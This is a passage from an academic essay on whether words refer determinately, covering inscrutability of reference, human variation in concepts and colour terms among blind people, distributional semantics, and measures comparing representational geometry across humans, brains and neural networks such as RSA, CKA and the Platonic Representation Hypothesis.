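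Wright also proposed a criterion of psychological simplicity, which could rule out even a scheme of this kind. Calvo Garzón thinks the criterion would make sense if people thought in an inner language whose symbols combine like words. An interpreter could then presumably ask which symbols a speaker needs in order to use "rabbit", and the standard scheme might require fewer than the alternative.

He contrasts this with the recurrent networks that Jeff Elman built in the early 1990s. These networks receive a sentence one word at a time, combine each word with a record of their previous state, and learn to predict the next word. Words used in similar ways end up close together in a network's space of activity, and a sentence forms a path through that space. The path for "boy who boys chase chases boy" differs from the path for "boys who boys chase chase boy", so the network can keep track of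 grammatical number. But nothing in the points or paths supports taking a word to refer to rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Calvo Garzón concludes that psychological simplicity is neutral between standard and deviant reference in such a system.

Calvo Garzón extends the argument to comparisons between networks. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell had measured how similar two networks' concepts are by comparing the distances between representations within each. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought this could support a robust theory of translation. Calvo Garzón replies that the measure still permits more than one translation between the same two networks.

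Calvo Garzón's argument removes one reason to prefer standard reference, but neutrality between schemes isn't evidence for a deviant one, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of reasons. Elman's networks received only strings of words, so they had no direct contact with rabbits that could have counted for or against any scheme.

### Sharing a reference that is indeterminate

If none of the replies succeeds and reference is indeterminate, Ana and Ben might still refer to the same thing. Suppose each speaks the language of Felix, Rex and Big Ben, and all six schemes are equally correct for each speaker. If their schemes can vary independently, there are 36 combinations. "Felix" has the same referent for both speakers in 12 of them, and all three names do in only 6, so it is indeterminate whether Ana and Ben share a reference.

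If we treat their two languages as one, and "Ana's Felix is Ben's Felix" is true, then any permutation *π* of the combined language moves both names together, because *π(x)* = *π(y)* exactly when *x* = *y*. The two names therefore share a referent on every scheme, even though nothing settles which object it is.

A link between Ana and Ben, such as a conversation or a shared tradition of using the name, would have to make the sentence true. Their similar use of the names can't do so, since the 36 combinations already assumed it. The result also assumes that "is" keeps its usual meaning when it expresses identity. Lewis notes that Putnam's argument gives logical words this special treatment without justifying it.

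### What the proofs assume

Donald Davidson accepted extreme inscrutability. J. R. G. Williams argues that its consequences are unacceptable because one can choose a different permutation for each moment. Someone might say "Felix is a cat" and "all cats are animals", and conclude that Felix is an animal. Each sentence would have the right truth value when the person says it, but nothing would guarantee that "Felix" refers to the same thing throughout, and good reasoning seems to need that guarantee.

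This gives a reason to look for a faulty premise, and J. R. G. Williams identifies the philosophical premise that the mathematics doesn't prove: the only test of an assignment of reference is whether it gets the values of whole sentences right. The theorem shows only that many assignments give whole sentences the same values. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, finds a similar premise in Quine and Davidson, who hold that reference depends only on the use of language and understand use in behaviourist terms.

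Even the principle of charity may not require that premise. Jackman observes that Davidson's conclusion needs a further principle, that any permutation of a satisfactory theory fits the evidence equally well, and doubts that Davidson's method of interpretation requires it. J. R. G. Williams (2008), in *Permutations and foster problems*, argues that it is far from clear whether the permutation argument works in Davidson's own kind of theory, which gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. The principle needed to make it work revives an older objection, that such a theory can get all these conditions right without giving the meanings of the sentences.

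The proofs therefore apply to use described as a pattern of relations or as a set of sentences held true. Even internal use normally also includes the inputs at the system's boundary that cause a representation. If we connect the weekday system to a calendar and the note system to a microphone, their uses differ, although their distances still match. This extra information doesn't help with Twin Earth, where both liquids send the same light to the eye.

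## How much use varies among people and across bodies of text

Putnam stipulated that the two Oscars use "water" in exactly the same way. Real speakers never match so closely, but most people would say that they refer to the same finches, bananas and presidents. The differences between real speakers give a baseline for machines. If a person and a model differ in how they use words no more than two ordinary people do, the size of the difference is no reason to think that their words refer to different things.

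### Counting the concepts behind a common noun

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States online. Each person got one target, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians, and compared it with all 36 pairs of the other nine. Someone given "finch", for example, had to say whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

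People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues then estimated how many groups of like-minded people lay behind the answers for each word. Their statistical method, called a Chinese restaurant process, starts with a preference for few groups. With their settings, the probability it gives in advance to dividing *n* people into groups of sizes *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ is

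> (*x*₁ − 1)! × … × (*x*ₖ − 1)! / *n*!

For three people, the method starts with a probability of 1/3 that they all belong to one group and 1/6 that each belongs to a separate group. The answers then raise or lower the probability of each division. The method assumes that two members of the same group give matching answers 88% of the time, the rate at which individuals agreed with themselves, and that members of different groups match half the time.

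If the sample contains only two people, they count as having the same concept of a finch when they agree on at least 26 of the 36 comparisons. One group and two groups start out equally probable. Each matching answer multiplies the odds in favour of one group by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. In a larger sample, other people's answers can change the threshold.

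With samples of up to about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues then borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If many groups have only one member, there are probably others that the sample didn't reach. The basic version is

> *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of groups observed among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. Suppose 90 people fall into eight groups, four with one member and two with two members. The estimate is 8 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 12. A refined version of the formula gave totals of up to about 50 for some words.

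Counting groups exaggerates the diversity if nearly everyone belongs to the same one, so the chance that two random people fall into the same group is more informative. That chance ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet don't share our concept, but for animals at the top of the range, most pairs of people do.

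They also report that agreement between people averages 50%, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This figure is hard to interpret. If a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. But the reported figures for single words are as low as 33%, so they can't be simple rates of agreement.

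Participants guessed that about two thirds of the others would agree with an answer, whether 80% actually did or almost nobody did. Their guesses were higher only for answers that nearly everyone gave.

### Whether the groups differ in reference

The results for politicians suggest that these groups have little to do with reference. Americans use "Abraham Lincoln" to refer to one man, not nine, yet people fell into more groups for politicians' names than for animal words. Presumably people in different groups have different opinions about the same politicians.

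They may even have the same beliefs. Someone who knows that penguins are birds and that they swim could liken them to chickens or to whales, depending on which fact seems more relevant. The questions were repeated within the same session, so the 88% shows only that people stuck to one way of comparing during that session. They might have chosen another a month later.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues note that participants may have understood "graceful" differently, which is an example of the problem Fodor and Lepore raise for similarity.

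The count also depends on the questions. Marti and colleagues expect that more items, or more borderline ones, would reveal more groups. A word therefore doesn't have a fixed number of variants, at least as measured by this method.

They say that theories of communication will have to deal with "differences in word referents". But neither experiment asked anyone to decide whether a particular bird was a finch. William Labov's 1973 study of cups and bowls, which they cite, came closer to measuring extension, using the same kind of test as Ana and Ben's photographs. He found that people draw the boundary between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree most about unusual vessels.

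If everyone in these experiments refers to the same finches, the results illustrate many-one determination well, because two people can give different answers to a third of the questions about finches and still be talking about the same birds.

### Colour words without sight

People blind from birth lack part of the ordinary use of colour words, because they never call something yellow in response to seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that John Locke thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to refer to their texture. Evidence about use can rule this out. In a 1985 study they cite, a blind four-year-old called Kelli already knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive them.

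Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, then correlated the counts between groups. A correlation of 1 means that both groups' counts rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

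| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Individual sighted people with sighted group | Individual blind people with sighted group | Individual blind people with blind group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The last three columns are averages over individuals. For shape, the gap between blind and sighted individuals was small enough to be due to chance. For colour, it was very large, and the blind participants hardly agreed with one another either. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups, so they don't seem to have had a different colour scheme of their own.

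Blind and sighted people differed most on colour, even though it was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than learning it from descriptions. This works well for feathers but poorly for colour, and the mistakes fit the explanation. Between 30% and 50% of blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while over 95% of sighted participants said they have skin. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe.

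Sharks are an exception. Most blind participants (55%) said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but these are too fine to see easily. The sighted participants were wrong more often, which makes sense only if both groups were talking about sharks.

People can also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when they sorted the foods into groups. A blind and a sighted person may therefore both believe that bananas are yellow, though the belief plays a different role in each person's thinking.

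Even beliefs about an object's colour aren't always shared. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues studied 20 blind and 19 sighted people in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to Barratt's account of the results, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour of bananas, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island. About half of each group explained the colours of things like stop signs by convention.

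Other tasks show the same mixture of overlap and difference. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), blind and sighted people matched musical tones to named colours in similar ways, except that the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green. Participants in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* ranked how similar colours are from their names alone, and every totally blind participant's rankings fell outside the range of those given by people with normal colour vision.

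Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, added a language model to the comparison. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and only one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful. A text-only version of GPT-4, now an old model, answered the same questions.

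Individual blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with the mean estimates of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for individuals in a separate sighted group. The correlation between GPT-4's estimates and those of individual participants averaged 0.50 for both blind and sighted people. The GPT-4 figure isn't quite comparable with the first two, because they use a mean over 40 people, which removes individual quirks and tends to raise correlations.

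The difference within each pair is a stricter test because it removes the effect of shape. On this measure, GPT-4 correlated with the blind group at 0.60 but with the sighted group at 0.23, which could be due to chance. The blind and sighted groups correlated at 0.51. With only 30 pairs, it would be risky to conclude much from the differences between these correlations.

The explanations also differed. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, and a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual referred to most of the manuals it had "seen", although it had only processed text. A model's stated reasons therefore seem to be poor evidence of how it reached a judgement.

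Most people would accept that a blind person who says "bananas are blue" is wrong about bananas, and that the speaker's word "blue" refers to blue. An externalist can explain this by deference, since the speaker would accept correction from people who can see. If that is right, two speakers can share a referent without sharing the perceptual part of use. Like the Omaha example, this case doesn't test the sufficiency thesis. It removes one reason for denying that a text-only model's words refer, but blind people, unlike the model, also handle fruit, live with sighted people and can ask questions about what they are holding.

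### Words in a growing body of text

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, tested the instability objection on small language models. Such models represent a word by its distribution, meaning which other words appear near it in a body of text, or corpus. Every word's representation therefore depends on its relations to other words, so adding text to the corpus could change every representation.

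The simplest kind of model only counts how often words occur near each other. In an example from Grindrod and colleagues, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", so its vector is (50, 77, 3). The vector for "cat" is (48, 4, 2) and for "bird" (0, 10, 47). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 0.61 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

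Adding text can make such a model unstable by moving its points (absolute instability) or by changing the distances between them (differential instability). A rigid mapping, such as rotating all the points together, preserves those distances and so produces only absolute instability. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability matters for communication, because a word's meaning in these models lies in its relations to other words. Focusing on these relations also answers part of Fodor and Lepore's objection about dimensions, since we can compare a word's nearest neighbours in two spaces that have no dimensions in common.

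They built a count model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but a tiny vocabulary. For each word, they counted the words up to ten places to its left and right. Then they added a short story by Ernest Hemingway, which made the corpus only 0.3% longer, and compared the lists of nearest neighbours.

They repeated the comparison on a larger scale with Word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from the words around it. The original corpus was a sample of Wikipedia with about 143 million words, to which they added the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, with about 21 million.

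| Word | Uses in original corpus | Uses in added text | Listed neighbours that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| "glass" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| "can" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | very many | very many | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
| "atomism" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

In Stein's novel, the closest words to "glass" were "chandeliers" and "prisms". Hemingway's story is set in a café, and after the addition the closest words were "saucer" and "waiter". "Know" stayed close to "understand", "see" and "think".

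Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's resistance to change is roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently people use it. They also expect larger corpora to be more stable. A rare word's position depends on the positions of common words, so it can vary less once those are stable.

Four words are weak evidence for a proportional relation, and these four don't separate the effect of a word's frequency from the effect of the share of its uses that came from the added text. That text supplied 71% of all the uses of "glass" and 99% of those of "atomism", but only 0.2% of those of "know". A rare word that didn't appear in the added text at all might have barely moved. The four words are even weaker evidence about consistency, because testing that would require comparing equally common words, some with one sense and some with several.

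Training Word2vec twice on the same text also gives different results. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution. But without knowing how much the neighbours of "atomism" change between two runs on the same text, we can't tell how much of the word's change came from the philosophy.

They also treat the rise in similarity between "know" and "understand", from 0.95231 to 0.95284, as a change in the absolute location of "know". But cosine similarity is a relation between two words, so by their own definition this is differential instability. Every value in the list changed slightly, and only the order of the neighbours stayed the same. The example shows that the differential changes were small, but someone who thinks that any change in a word's relations changes its meaning can still say that the meaning of "know" changed.

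### Whether these changes threaten communication

The reply to instability therefore still depends on how much similarity is enough. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees, so that no threshold is needed, or that there may be a threshold researchers can find by observing when people complain of misunderstandings. In their example, a guest tells a cook that they like peas but then finds marrowfat peas on the plate. They suggest that such mismatches are common, but that people call them failures only when they notice them.

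The guesses that Marti and colleagues collected suggest that complaints are a poor measure of whether speakers mean the same thing by a word. People who expect two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody does, will miss many mismatches. If nobody complains in a conversation about peas, the speakers may understand "peas" in the same way, or a difference may have gone unnoticed because nobody served any peas.

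The experiment also follows one system as it takes in more text, which is more like one person reading than two people talking. The model of Stein's novel and the enlarged model have no neighbours for "glass" in common, but even if we treat them as two speakers, that doesn't tell us whether they could talk about a glass on a table. To test this more directly, researchers could train a model on what each of two people has read or written and compare the results with how well those people understand each other.

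A word's neighbours can change whether or not its extension does. The new neighbours of "glass" partly reflect a shift from the material to the drinking vessel, so the word's extension changed too. The philosophy articles also changed the neighbours of "atomism", but the word presumably still named the same doctrines. Conversely, Putnam's "elm" and "beech" might have almost the same neighbours in a transcript of everything he said about trees, even though they refer to different trees. Grindrod and colleagues make a reasonable case that adding text needn't disrupt a whole vocabulary, but their evidence concerns which words resemble one another and doesn't settle what those words refer to.

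### Why a range of normal variation doesn't establish the thesis

Suppose researchers measured the difference in use between many pairs of speakers. The largest difference between speakers who share a referent would show how much use can vary while the referent stays the same. As with the letter grades, it wouldn't show how similar two speakers' use must be to guarantee a shared referent, because that depends on the smallest difference in use between speakers with different referents.

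The studies of finches and colours assume that their participants refer to the same things, so they show only how much use can vary among people who share a referent. The assumption is sensible, because without it we couldn't say that half the blind participants were missing a fact about bananas, or that most sighted people are wrong about sharks. But the data can't then also explain why the participants share a referent. A model whose judgements fall within the human range uses a word no more unusually than some people do. Whether it shares their referent depends on whether it also has whatever keeps their reference fixed, which might be deference or contact with actual bananas.

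To find the smallest difference in use between speakers who refer to different things, researchers would need to identify such speakers without relying on how similar their use is. They could let people examine real birds in good light and see which corrections they accept about which ones are finches. Two people who gave the same answers to all 36 comparisons might still count different birds as finches.

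## Comparing the geometry of representations on shared inputs

The studies of finches and colours measured use through people's answers. Researchers can also compare the internal states behind the answers in artificial networks and, to some extent, in brains. They give two systems the same inputs and measure how similar their representational geometries are, meaning the patterns of distances between the internal states that the inputs produce. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how such measurements relate to content.

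### Churchland's state spaces and the colour networks

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, from the late 1980s, treats closeness in a network's space of activity as similarity of meaning. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that this would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike and why they recognise a word faster just after a related one. But applying this view to two networks requires a way to compare them. If one has three hidden units (the units between input and output) and another has ten, the state for "red" is a list of three numbers in the first and ten numbers in the second.

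Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by comparing distances instead of positions. For *m* inputs, they calculate all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of states in each network, then correlate the two lists. For example, suppose three invented networks each receive the inputs red, orange and blue. Network X has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (0, 4). Network Y has three hidden units and represents red as (0, 0, 0), orange as (3, 6, 6) and blue as (8, −8, 4).

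| Distance between | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| red and blue | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| orange and blue | 5 | 15 | 6 |

Every distance in Y is three times the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation is 1 even though the networks differ in size. For X and Z, the differences from the mean distance are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2.67, 1.33, 1.33), and the correlation is 4/(√2 × √10.67) ≈ 0.87. Shifting, turning, flipping or enlarging a whole cloud of points doesn't change the result.

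Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks they trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of light at different wavelengths, encoded in four ways that they compare to the senses of different species.

- The "real" encoding gave a network 12 measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the 12 as eight binary digits, making 96 inputs.
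- The "Gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units, with the most activity in the units nearest its value.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's place in the list, as three decimal digits. This still carried some information, because the list was in order of colour.

In the first experiment, each network had three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting points correlated above 0.87. Networks with the real, binary and Gaussian encodings correlated above 0.8 with one another, and somewhat less with networks using the sequential encoding. In the second experiment, networks with the same encoding and three to ten hidden units correlated at 0.93 on average. Their hidden states correlated with their own inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential encoding, so training had produced most of the shared geometry.

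The result for different "species" is weaker than it looks. Three of the encodings carry the same 12 measurements, and the real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 before any training. Only the sequential encoding had truly different inputs, and networks with that encoding correlated with the "real" ones at only about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which pushes each network to group its reds together and separate them from its blues. Agreement in sorting was therefore an assumption of the experiments, which show that systems that sort alike can also have similar geometry.

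### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge about comparing spaces with different dimensions. They replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness, and a concept's position on it reflects how hard the person believes the thing is. A method for matching brain states across brains with different numbers of neurons therefore doesn't show that the matched states have similar content. That needs a separate argument, which they say Churchland doesn't give.

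In their example, one person's concepts vary only in hardness, colour and weight. A second person's concepts also vary in how alive things are, and this person thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, and rocks have the same position on the three shared dimensions, but the two concepts of a rock don't seem very similar.

This is a good objection to Churchland's idea of embedding a smaller space in a larger one, but a correlation of distances could reflect the difference. The second person represents rocks as closer to animals than the first person does, which would lower the correlation if the inputs included some animals. If the inputs were all stones, the difference might not show up. The method therefore measures how much such a difference matters, but the result depends on the choice of inputs, and the method doesn't determine which choice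 is right.

Laakso and Cottrell claim that points in two spaces represent the same thing exactly when they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. This claim can't be right as it stands, because the circle of weekdays and the circle of notes have the same distances but represent different things. The claim sounds plausible for the colour networks because Laakso and Cottrell had already labelled each state with the colour sample that produced it.

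Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that a defender of Churchland can't use these simulations to answer another part of Fodor and Lepore's attack. People with different histories pick up different incidental beliefs about the same things, and a theory of content has to explain what those people share. The colour networks all learned from the same samples and labels, so none had information about red that the others lacked.

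### Three ways to score a match

Neuroscientists had a similar problem, since a computer model has no units that obviously correspond to the measurement points of a brain scan. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method for relating brain activity, behaviour and models. For each system, researchers make a table of how much its responses to each pair of inputs differ, then compare the tables. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, explains that researchers can use the same kind of table to compare different people, different brain regions, or humans with monkeys.

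Write *D*_X(*i*, *j*) for the dissimilarity of inputs *i* and *j* in system X. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then calculates

> RSA = the correlation of *D*_X(*i*, *j*) with *D*_Y(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of inputs.

With ordinary distances, this is Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Much recent work uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

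> CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. We can also calculate it from pairs of inputs. For each pair, including each input paired with itself, multiply the two rows number by number and add up the products. CKA is the cosine similarity between the list this gives for X and the list for Y.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input *i*, let *N*_X(*i*) be the set of the *k* inputs closest to it in X. The score for *n* inputs is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common:

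> overlap = (1/*n*) × Σ |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)| / *k*

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | dissimilarities of all pairs | which unit does what, and the position, orientation and scale of the cloud |
| CKA | products of all pairs of rows | the same, and in effect most directions in which the states vary little |
| Neighbour overlap | which inputs are closest | all distances, and the arrangement of everything beyond the nearest *k* |

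Nearest-neighbour overlap and distance correlation can disagree sharply. Suppose one system places cat, kitten, car, truck, apple and pear along a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, and another swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit. Each item keeps the same closest neighbour, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is a perfect 1, but the pairwise distances in the two systems correlate at about −0.09.

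These measures also don't test whether later processing uses the states they compare. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why RSA has led to contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate vision.

### Comparing human judgements with models

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, started with human ratings of how similar 360 photographs of rocks look. They asked several models that accept both images and text to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They then turned each set of ratings into points in an eight-dimensional space and rotated the models' spaces to fit the human dimensions as closely as possible.

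They compared dimensions because a single overall score can hide agreement. Suppose a person and a model compare four rocks, one for each combination of light or dark and fine- or coarse-grained. If the person gives lightness ten times the weight of grain size and the model does the reverse, the distances they assign between the rocks correlate at −0.49, even though both rely on the same two properties.

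GPT-4o, an older model, correlated with people at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. Hue improved to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues gave the model's space ten dimensions instead of eight. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.75 for hue with eight dimensions. Rotation could produce only a small accidental fit, since even eight freely chosen weights would give a correlation of about √(8/359) ≈ 0.15 for unrelated data. An image classifier without language scored 0.009 for hue, which is no better than chance.

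The match between GPT-4o and people is between two sets of ratings, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o's internal activity is arranged. Sanders and colleagues used internal states for the image classifier and for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and those states agreed less well with human ratings.

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the models' spaces could predict how people classify rocks. Participants in an earlier experiment had learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. A standard model of categorisation assumes that people are more likely to put a rock in a category the more it resembles the examples they have seen from that category. With only the basic eight dimensions, this categorisation model predicted people's choices better from GPT-4o's or Llama 4's ratings than from human ratings. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and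 the researchers suggest that the language models capture a less noisy version of human perception.

But these predictions also cover people's mistakes. If learners often take a dark gabbro for basalt, a good prediction will include that mistake. Whether the rock is basalt depends on what it is made of and how it formed, so a space can match how rocks look to people without matching what their words for rocks refer to.

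### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and chance agreement

Minyoung Huh and colleagues started the current dispute in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They observed that the internal geometries of neural networks become more alike as the networks get larger and better, even when one processes text and the other images. They explain this by proposing that all capable models learn to approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that Huh and colleagues connect this to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. If the hypothesis is true, systems with very different origins should become alike in at least the geometric part of their internal use.

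Researchers give a vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model the matching captions. They then score the similarity of every pair of layers across the two models and take the highest score as the models' alignment. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on this test for reasons unrelated to shared structure.

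One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two systems represent each of *n* inputs by *d* numbers drawn independently at random from a normal distribution. Gröger and colleagues show that the numerator of CKA, with the products divided by *n* − 1, then averages *d*²/(*n* − 1). On the same assumptions, the denominator is about *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1). The expected score for two unrelated systems is therefore roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*).

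| Units per layer, with 1,024 inputs | Approximate CKA of two unrelated systems |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

This happens because random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart. Each input resembles only itself, and CKA gives a high score to two systems that share this pattern. The states of real networks vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance scores are usually lower. Neighbour overlap has a chance score of *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

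Depth is the other reason. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 random scores is higher than the best of 100. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle which caption goes with which image and repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find a threshold *τ* that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For measures with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

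> (observed score − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if the observed score is below *τ*.

A raw score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked how closely alignment tracked the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
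|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, from fitting one cloud onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that the trend in overall geometry largely disappears, but that models increasingly share the same neighbours for each input. They found no such match in the distances themselves, even among close inputs. They call their revision the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, since systems with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but systems with the same neighbours can differ in geometry, as the example of the cats, vehicles and fruit shows.

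The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, so some of the trend in overall geometry may be real. Gröger and colleagues say that there is no true scale of similarity to check against, and that they report whether there is evidence of convergence without proving or disproving it. Their shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false if many of the images belong to related groups.

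### Separating neighbours from distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either change could explain the difference in results. Their September 2026 study adds a measure that covers the whole cloud of points but ignores distances. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) had already extended RSA similarly for brains.

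The new measure compares two systems' minimum spanning trees. To build each tree, an algorithm starts with all the inputs separate, goes through the links between them from shortest to longest, and keeps a link only if it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. The resulting *n* − 1 links connect all *n* inputs. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the example with six items, both trees link cat to kitten, car to truck, and apple to pear. One also links kitten to car and truck to apple, while the other links kitten to apple and pear to car. They share three links out of five, so the score is 0.6.

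You and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models with this measure and calibrated the scores for chance. They found significant overlap in both neighbours and trees for every pair, and both kinds of overlap generally increased with the models' ability. They conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones. But the tree isn't independent of neighbourhoods, because it always contains the link from each input to its closest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. This may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across model pairs.

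You et al. then gave less weight to a shared link the more its length differed between the two systems. If the lengths are *a* and *b*, after adjusting for the overall scale of each system, the weight is exp(−|log *a* − log *b*|/*τ*). The parameter *τ* controls how quickly the weight falls as the lengths diverge, and is separate from the chance threshold above.

| *τ* | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Share of neighbour score left | Share of tree score left |
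|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a smaller *τ* penalises any mismatch more. But they also rose less steeply with model ability, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Better models agree more about which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on how far apart those inputs are. Local and global scores differed clearly only at the strictest settings. You et al. acknowledge that a spanning tree captures just one kind of global structure.

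### Untrained networks

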